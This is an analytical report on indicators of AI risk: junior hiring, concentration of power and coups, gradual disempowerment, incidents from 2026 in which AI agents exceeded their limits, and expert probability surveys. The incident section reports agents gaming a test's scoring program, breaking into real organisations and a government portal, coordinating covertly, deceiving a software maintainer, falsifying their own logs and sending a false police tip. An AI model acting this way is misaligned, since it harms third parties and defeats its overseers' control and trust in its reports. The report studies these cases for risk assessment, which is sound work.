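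Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to supervise and train over video calls. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they examined AI and remote work separately, greater exposure to either went with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they examined both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

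The timing partly supports this explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside.

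Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result when they applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, where it reduced their 18-point gap only to 15 points. The two teams measured different things, since one counted young employees and the other the junior share of new hires. Lambert and Schindler's data also ended in 2025, and they do not rule out strong effects of AI. Most of the shift to remote work happened in 2020 and 2021, so it seems a poor explanation for a gap that was still widening in 2026, unless firms were slow to change how they hire. Following firms that have brought their staff back to the office could help separate the causes, because junior hiring should recover there if remote work is the cause.

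Evidence from other countries is just as divided. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that the number of people aged 20–24 working full time in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). The EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on young people. Between 2022 and 2025, the rate at which young Europeans started new jobs fell from 17.9% to 15.9%, or about a ninth, while the rate for people aged 30–49 fell by about an eighth. In Canada, Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports the reverse of the pattern AI would cause. The youth hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in those AI could most easily replace.

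The share of firms using AI provides another check, because AI can't replace many workers in firms that don't use it. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Fewer firms used AI in 2022 and 2023, which makes it harder to blame AI for falls in hiring that began then. But *You’re (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that hiring of people aged 22–24 in the most exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Firms may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do soon, or the drop may have had another cause.

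| Evidence | Reading it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues: 19% gap, still widening | AI is reducing the number of first jobs in exposed occupations | About half the gap disappears after adjusting for education |
| Fairlie and Wu: no spike in summer 2026 | No sudden crisis for graduates | Can miss slow change and moves into worse jobs |
| Lambert and Schindler: AI's effect shrinks beside that of remote work | Remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring | Data end in 2025 |
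| Eurofound: similar slowdown for young and older workers | A general cooling of the job market | Broad age group, 15–29 |
| Census Bureau: 22% of American firms use AI | AI has had limited reach so far | Large employers count the same as small ones |

On this evidence, an assessor could report that young people's prospects in exposed occupations have worsened in the United States and probably Germany, that it is uncertain how much AI contributed, and that the effect is far below a strategic threshold. This may change in the next few years. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff over two years, and their hiring of beginners even more. Managers were less willing to use AI in place of a new junior employee when the tasks required judgement. Expectations are a weak guide to what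 firms will do, but they are available before the hiring figures.

None of these indicators measures the later shortage of experts that a fall in junior hiring would cause. People become experts by doing junior work. If firms hire a fifth fewer beginners between 2025 and 2030, the shortage of people with ten years' experience will appear between 2035 and 2040, and no government will be able to correct it quickly.

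### Concentration of power

Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and they depend on a few suppliers of computing. According to the UK Government, two companies had 70–90% of the British cloud computing market in 2023. It worries that dominant technology companies could threaten to leave unless governments grant them low taxes and lighter rules. That would give the companies unusual bargaining power, although they would still need governments to agree.

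In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe a more extreme danger. Anyone seizing a state, or staying in office illegally, has so far needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a small group would need far fewer willing helpers.

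Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could order military AI systems that obey one person rather than the law. Someone at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would carry it into every agency that used the model. Or a few people could have sole access to a model that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

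A plot with fewer participants is also easier to hide. If each participant independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 13% with 100 participants (0.98<sup>100</sup>) and 82% with ten.

The argument depends on AI being able to replace people who use force, and at present it mostly can't. Armies still consist of people, and a government can't hold a capital city with software alone. Officials, judges and foreign governments would also have to accept the new rulers, or at least not resist. Competition between developers is a weaker protection than it looks, because the plotters only need an advantage over the people defending the constitution. A Chinese model a few months behind the best American models would do nothing to stop a coup in Washington.

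Some safety measures make this risk worse. When OpenAI restricts a cyber model to approved customers, fewer criminals can use it, but those with access gain a larger advantage over everyone else. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers share such capabilities with several independent bodies, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and train models to refuse to help anyone take power illegally. The dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on military use shows why the last proposal is difficult, because a company that can refuse a government's orders is a check on that government but also another small group with power over the state.

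Useful indicators include how many months a developer uses a model internally before independent testers can examine it, how many people must approve a change to a military model's training, and whether police and soldiers could still refuse an order in practice once AI systems do part of their work. None of these requires forecasting how capable AI will become.

### Gradual disempowerment as an argument

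People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that ordinary competition could remove humans from most of the roles that give them influence. The argument has roughly these premises.

1. Governments, companies and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences.
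2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute in nearly all of these roles.
3. Competition will push institutions to use the substitute, even if many of the people in charge would prefer not to.
4. Institutions that need people less will pay less attention to what they want, and votes and laws won't be enough to prevent this.
5. Losses in one area will speed up losses in others. For example, companies that earn their profits with AI could use the money to influence lawmakers.
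6. By the time most people object, they will no longer have the means to reverse the change.

If all six premises are true, humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever disobeyed an instruction.

Oil states offer a partial test of the idea that governments neglect people they don't need. A government that lives on oil revenue needs little tax from its citizens, and several such governments are harsh dictatorships. But Norway was already a strong democracy when it became rich from oil, and it has remained one. This suggests institutions can outlast the economic need that helped to create them. It doesn't settle the question, because Norway still needs its citizens to teach, nurse, police and fight, and the argument is about a country that would not need them for such work.

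Competition pushes organisations to replace people with AI, but laws can limit that pressure. A hospital that replaced its surgeons with an unlicensed machine would save money but lose its licence. The claim that people could never reverse the change is the hardest to test, because clear evidence would come only when it was too late to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues support the claim with reasoning and historical comparisons, not measurements.

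### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the assumption that AI will replace people quickly and almost everywhere. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, developing products from it, first using those products, and reorganising work around them. Progress in the laboratory can be rapid while reorganisation takes decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around the motors, about 40 years after the first power stations. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, safety rules slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor cite survey data from August 2024 in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted at most 3.5% of working hours. They expect people's work to shift increasingly towards directing and checking AI systems, and institutions to adapt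 as they did to electricity and the internet.

The adoption figures fit this view less clearly than they first appear to. Going from 22% to 80% of American firms using AI will take almost ten years if the share keeps rising by four points every eight months, but a little over four years if it keeps growing by the same proportion. New technologies often spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again, so we can't tell from early figures which estimate is closer. In software, where the product is already digital and tests can check the work, adoption has been much faster than the 40 years it took to reorganise factories.

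Slow adoption alone would also not refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument is about gradual change. It would give institutions more time to respond, but they would still have to use that time. The two positions differ most on whether the people who supervise AI will keep real control. A country could automate most tasks and stay under human control if the supervisors understand the work and can overrule the machine, but supervisors who approve whatever appears on the screen have no real control. The fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate suggests, though only weakly, that such skills may not maintain themselves, and a long decline in junior hiring would leave fewer people with the experience to supervise.

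### Indicators that could separate the positions by 2030

Both positions predict that people will use AI more, so rising use is little help in judging which is right. The following indicators are more useful. The income thresholds are suggestions, not established values.

| Indicator | If AI is a normal technology | If disempowerment has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Workers affected by the employment gap | The gap for ages 22–25 stops widening as firms redesign junior jobs | The gap spreads to workers in their thirties and forties |
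| Share of national income that goes to workers | Stays within one point of its 2022 level | Falls by three points or more without a recession |
| Officials' scores on tests without AI | Recover after agencies retrain staff | Keep falling even where agencies know about the problem |
| Response when an important AI system fails | Staff take over within hours | Nobody can do the work by hand |
| Response to a serious public harm | Lawmakers tighten the rules and companies comply | Governments decide they can't afford to restrict the system |

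Some of these rows deserve more weight because the two positions differ more on how likely the outcome is. Suppose an assessor considers the positions equally likely, and thinks the gap has a 60% chance of spreading to workers aged 35–40 by 2030 if disempowerment has begun and a 15% chance if AI is a normal technology. If the gap does spread, the probability that disempowerment has begun rises from 50% to 80%, which is 60 divided by the sum of 60 and 15. A wider gap among the youngest workers might have an 80% chance if disempowerment has begun and a 60% chance if AI is a normal technology, so seeing it would raise the probability only to 57%.

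Agencies can make an indicator unreliable by turning it into a target. If managers reward caseworkers for overruling the AI, caseworkers will overrule it at random, and the override rate will look good while their judgement gets worse. Tests with known answers are harder to manipulate, as are unannounced exercises in which an office works for a day without the AI. Economists can choose a baseline for jobs at any time because payroll records already exist for the years before ChatGPT. But nobody can reconstruct how well officials judged cases before they had AI, so agencies have to start testing officials' judgement before installing the system.

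## Learning from incidents in which AI systems exceeded their limits

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily restore it. A gradual loss would show up in indicators over several years, but a sudden one has never happened to a country, so nobody can calculate its frequency from past cases. Engineers faced the same problem with nuclear reactors and partly solved it by studying near misses, events that could have led to a disaster but didn't. Developers and testers disclosed enough incidents in 2026 for assessors of AI to try the same method.

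### Precursors

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there took more than two hours to stop the leak, and part of the core melted.

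The Ohio event was a precursor, an event that completes some of the steps towards a disaster. The American nuclear regulator now routinely looks for such events. Its analysts estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, and they count the event as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of meltdowns for a year, even if none occurred. For example, a year with one precursor at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000 had an expected 0.0011 meltdowns.

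A workable rule is to count an event as an incident if an agent exceeded a limit that people had set and at least one safeguard failed to stop it. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes a case that falls just outside this rule. Over five days, two of xAI's agents made 31 requests for company email, calendars and other data without their owners' approval, although one owner had repeatedly told the agent not to. xAI attributed the requests to a built-in feature. A gateway blocked all of them, so an assessor should record the case as a safeguard that worked.

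### The main cases of 2026

During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and offline. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had been leaving one another messages in a shared software store since May, and some had reached the internet. One team noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not understand what was happening. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

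By 8 July the agents had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used it and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the program did not contain.

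That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's models had broken into three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data and carried on after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

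In an internal test without the usual safeguards, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending, a task unrelated to hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

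The fourth case happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in late July in which some agents acted against real people and organisations. The worst agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

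### Counting the opportunities

An assessor has to know how many times an incident could have occurred, because 10 incidents in 1,000 runs are more worrying than 20 in 100,000. AISI, unusually, published the number of runs. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4.5% to 14.5%.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
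|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8% therefore depends on which models AISI happened to run most. If every run had used Mythos 5, the same rate would have produced about 25 bad runs instead of 10. The zero is also uncertain, since 44 runs without an incident are consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%.

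The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Linked runs carry less information than independent ones. If the 122 runs were equivalent to only 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3.5% to 18%. Counting actions instead of runs would make this problem worse, because most of the 19 actions AISI listed came from one agent's sustained effort.

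Anthropic reviewed far more runs, 141,006, and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. This low rate isn't directly comparable with AISI's figure, because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. If the connection was open and the intended target was out of reach in only 60 of those runs, the rate in those conditions would be 10%. Anthropic hasn't published the actual number of such runs, so nobody can tell whether its models behaved better than the ones AISI tested or just had fewer chances to misbehave.

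### Why 8% is not the rate in ordinary use

AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had given the agents the hard task of breaking into a network and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Customers rarely use the models under any of these conditions, let alone all of them.

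After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. Dividing AISI's 8% by 100 would not give a reliable rate for those customers, because OpenAI tested different models on a different exercise, and ordinary requests, such as organising a calendar, don't involve hacking.

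The true rate could be tiny and still produce many incidents. If people gave agents 50 million tasks a day and one in a million went badly wrong, there would be 50 incidents a day. The Medicare case and a smaller incident in Philadelphia suggest that the starting task does not have to be hostile. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, and the model sent a police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam. Both incidents happened in company tests, so they too provide little evidence about ordinary customers.

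### How reporting distorts the record

| Case | When it happened | How the operator found it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Security alert on 19 July |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | Search of old records on 23–24 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Search of old records, by 12 August |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Security alert on 28 July |

Two of the four incidents came to light only because a company went back and checked. The victims would not have reported them. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations affected in its case, and neither had noticed the break-in. The Australian government had not noticed either.

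The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard people search. Suppose 20 incidents happen in one year and developers find 10% of them, then 10 happen the next year and they find 80%. The number of known incidents rises from two to eight, even though the real number halves. A company that never searches its records will appear to have the fewest incidents, so an assessor should ask each developer how many runs it has reviewed before comparing their incident counts.

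Dates can also distort incident counts. The OECD's public database has a September entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), for events between April and July. A monthly count of entries could therefore show a surge in September that was partly a surge in disclosure. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but it gives no source, so the figure doesn't belong in a count.

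Independent investigation helps but has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also acknowledge that a report on one company's failures might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This concern affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions.

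They found that in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated, agents had succeeded in falsifying small parts of the log of their own actions. An assessor should therefore give more weight to logs that the agents could not reach, such as those kept by an outside network provider.

### From an incident to national loss of control

People regained control in all four cases, so none was a loss of control on a national scale. In a national loss of control, agents might copy themselves from a developer's computers to rented ones in several countries and get into a payment network. Banks would be unable to tell the agents' instructions from those of their own staff. Each time engineers removed the agents from one system, others would return from elsewhere, and the government could restore order only by shutting down payments altogether. This scenario requires four things beyond what happened in the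 incidents of 2026.

| Addition | Closest the incidents came | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence after people intervene | Agents set up a new message board after repairs erased the old one | No reported case of agents running on after staff ended their runs |
| Scale | About 700 agents in one attack | Models running on computers outside the developer's reach |
| Access to critical systems | Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, files on a government portal | Control of power, payments or weapons |
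| Failure of human response | A warning in late May that did not reach the right people | Responders who could not stop the agents once they understood |

"Persistence" has two meanings here, and the table covers only one. Anthropic uses the word for a model that works around an obstacle instead of stopping, as Anderson reports, and this is common in the 2026 record. The word can also describe an agent that survives attempts to switch it off. Such an agent is much more dangerous, and it needs computing power and a copy of the model that its operator can't delete. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere, and OpenAI found no sign of continuing access to the Medicare portal.

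The incident in OpenAI's research cluster deserves more attention than the one involving the Medicare files, although it got less press coverage. Engineers use a developer's own computers to stop agents, so agents that controlled enough of those computers could weaken the human response as well as gain access. The four additions are therefore not independent of one another, just as the steps in a cyberattack are not.

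Response time is the easiest of the four to measure. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours of the first message on the July board, but OpenAI's alert came 11 days after that message. AISI took about three days to notice its own agents and an hour to contain them. In Australia, the delays continued after discovery. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least 29 days after its security team had documented the breach. It wrote to a mailbox meant for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for another nine days. OpenAI attributed its own part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Such a delay matters little for a statistics portal, but it would account for most of the harm in a breach of a payment network.

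An assessor can treat a single incident as the nuclear analysts do. Take the malicious code that AISI's agent offered to a software project, and suppose that a maintainer would accept such code one time in 10, that one such project in 100 feeds into a critical system, and that defenders would fail to remove the code in time one time in 100. The attempt would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing national harm. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows an assessor what to find out next. With 10,000 such attempts in a year, the chance that at least one would cause national harm would rise to about 10%.

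### Early warnings or faulty set-ups

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it is a major warning shot and might be the last. The best evidence for this view is that some agents continued after noting in their reasoning that they were out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, so training may have reinforced the behaviour.

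Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. The Three Mile Island accident also followed a missed warning, an incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant 18 months earlier. In the OpenAI case, the events were seven weeks apart.

Anthropic, by contrast, considers its own incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around a model) than to a failure of the model's values. Its models had been told to break into a system and wrongly assured that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Faulty tasks also mattered at OpenAI. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the exercise, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity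 Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier describes such conduct in the AISI case as "genie behavior", meaning that the model carries out a request as worded, so the problem lies partly in the wording.

AI systems can behave better under the same pressure. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to take part. Of the three Anthropic models involved, only the newest stopped, though it still went further than it should have. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

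The faulty set-ups explain why the agents were able to exceed their limits better than they explain why some did so knowingly. AISI found unsanctioned actions even in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended. Ordinary workplaces also contain impossible tasks, wrong instructions and connections left open by mistake, so failures that depend on a faulty set-up can happen outside laboratories too. Still, simple repairs should remove a good part of this risk. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

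Testers could narrow the disagreement by giving the same models solvable tasks, clear limits and a simulated internet, then changing one condition at a time. If violations almost vanish when the tasks are solvable, the set-up was the main cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish, among other things, whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. AISI is still trying to work out when its agent understood that the maintainer was a real person, and the evidence so far is mixed. If the agent took him for a character in an exercise, it needs better instructions, but if it knew he was real and kept deceiving him, the incident would be a much more serious precursor.

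## Asking experts for probabilities

When records and experiments cannot provide a probability, such as the chance that a country will lose control of AI systems by 2036, an assessor can ask specialists to estimate it. Expert elicitation does this in a structured way, because people who answer casually tend to misread the question or copy the most senior person in the room.

### How to run an elicitation

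Suppose a ministry wants the probability that, before the end of 2030, an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut off electricity to at least a million people in the country for 24 hours or more. A sound procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose a panel that includes grid engineers as well as AI researchers, and some people who doubt that the danger is serious.
2. Define the event and the date so precisely that two strangers would agree in January 2031 on whether it had happened.
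3. Collect each person's estimate privately.
4. Share everyone's reasons without their names.
5. Let people revise their estimates.
6. Combine the answers by a method chosen in advance.
7. Report how far the answers differed, as well as the combined figure.

The panel needs a mix of backgrounds because specialists judge a danger by what they know best. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) call this familiarity bias in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*. In discussions they organised for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the UN's disarmament office, AI experts stressed the new abilities AI gives an attacker. Experts on a particular threat compared AI with earlier technologies and tended to see less change.

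Defining the event that experts are asked to forecast is harder than it looks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

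Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a version of this procedure called the Delphi method. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. They gave reasons, read one another's anonymous responses and could then change their ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and sharing reasons removes disagreements that come only from misreading the question. In the ministry's example, a panellist who answered 40% might have been thinking of a blackout anywhere in the world, and might drop to 3% after noticing that the question is about one country. But people may drift towards the majority without a good reason, so organisers should publish the first-round answers too.

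### The survey of national security practitioners

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). The respondents included retired generals and former senior White House staff, and 87% worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. The survey had a single round, so respondents did not see one another's reasons.

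| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Top three AI threats to US national security | Misuse by adversaries 72%, automated disinformation 51%, security flaws in AI systems 39%, people gradually ceding decisions to AI 39% |
| Year in which AI with human-level ability in all domains will emerge | Median 2032 |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%, middle half from 15% to 75% |
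| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe in return for the benefits of leading in AI | 35% said below 1%, 26% said 5% or more, 24% were too uncertain to say |

The ranking of threats depends partly on how IST divided them. Its option for misuse by adversaries covered both biological and cyber weapons. If these had been separate options, they might have split the vote and put disinformation first. Everyone also saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

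The median of 33% for loss of control is a poor summary of respondents' views. A quarter of them answered 15% or less, a quarter answered 75% or more, and the answers clustered towards the two ends. Respondents may have imagined different events, since "outside human control" could mean one agent for an hour or thousands of agents permanently. Someone who counted a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which became public just after the survey closed, could reasonably answer close to 100%. Far fewer respondents gave high probabilities for a catastrophe, so presumably many of them expected most losses of control to be much less severe.

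Public comments about the survey were less careful than the report. At least half of respondents put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at one in three or lower. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the launch that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. Another speaker said 70% thought AI already increases the risk of biological weapons and 33% thought it would within two or three years. These figures add up to 103%, whereas the report gives two-thirds for the two groups together.

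### What the 61% is based on

The most quoted result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) attributes this view to "a majority of national security experts". But only 56 of the 111 people surveyed gave a usable answer to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample.

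Even among those 56, it is uncertain whether a majority put the risk at or above their limit. Respondents chose from ranges, such as 1% to under 5%. About 25 people (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 22 (39%) in a lower one, and nine (16%) in the same one. IST counted those nine as "at or above", but some of them may be below their limit. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and would accept 4%, for example, would give the same range for both. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 61%.

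Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important issue, because they recruited respondents through professional networks and referrals. IST sent 350 invitations. Suppose 100 of the people invited were alarmed about AI and half of them answered, while only 60 of the other 250 did. Alarmed people would then make up 29% of those invited but 45% of those who answered. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. A repeat with a different sponsor would be more convincing, though this support doesn't show that the results are biased.

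The limitations section also mentions that all respondents were American and that 16 answered in an interview, where people may give the answer that sounds most responsible. Respondents gave their AI timelines as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an event. According to an appendix, 19 people gave years in an impossible order, such as a 50% chance by 2035 but a 90% chance by 2032. IST reordered two of these answers and kept only the middle year from the other 17. Ten minutes of practice with probabilities before the survey, and software that pointed out contradictions, would probably have prevented most of these mistakes.

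### How the question changes the answer

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered an AI disaster likely or unlikely depending on how it was defined. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. For an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

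Definitions may also explain much of the disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive. IST's respondents gave a median of 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute used a much stricter definition. The system must outperform 90% of human professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel must agree that this has happened. The two panels also had different members, so nobody can tell how much of the 18-year gap comes from the definition.

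Even the organisers can misread their own question. In 2025 the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. It reported the answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report and the summary post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed this out.

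The main result of Saeri and colleagues' study is that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies take no further measures. Their definition of catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. US regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standard a million deaths are at least 100 times as bad as losing $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes to them could move a risk across the 10% line.

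Combining those answers is a useful check on them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>). The risks overlap a great deal, so the combined chance is lower, but it can't be below the highest single figure, which is 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and cyberattack. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that if a major harm event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Together with the 62%, this implies a chance of only about 16% by 2031 for an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower threshold for deaths. The difference may be partly because the institute did not count intangible harms, and partly because people tend to give a higher total when they have to imagine each part of a danger separately.

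### How the panel and the time horizon change it

Answers also differ between groups. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance of the event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, compared with 62% for AI experts and 70% for superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes superforecasters as people chosen for their accuracy in forecasting geopolitical events. They were more pessimistic than the AI experts on this question, so alarm about AI extends beyond the people who work on it.

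The World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 leaders and experts to judge 33 global risks for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). According to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026*, harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, while misinformation ranked second and fourth over the same periods. A minister who read only the two-year list would probably ignore AI, except as a source of misinformation. But these ranks are not probabilities, and a risk can move up the list simply because others seem less serious. The Forum says the report "does not offer predictions".

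If the yearly risk were constant, the IST median of 33% over ten years would mean 18% over five (1 − 0.67<sup>0.5</sup>). For AI, this assumption probably puts too much of the risk in the early years, because systems are becoming more capable.

In SIPRI's exercise, 15 experts rated their concern about AI risks on a scale from 0 to 5. Fourteen gave the maximum to political misuse of AI, nine to cyberattacks and one to physical attacks. These ratings are enough to rank the three risks, but not to tell whether one is twice as likely as another. An expert's "concern" could reflect likelihood, severity or both.

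| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 American security practitioners | AI outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | Catastrophe from each of 24 risks by late 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Median 62% |
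| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | More than 10% of humanity killed, by 2050 | Median 1% to 5% |
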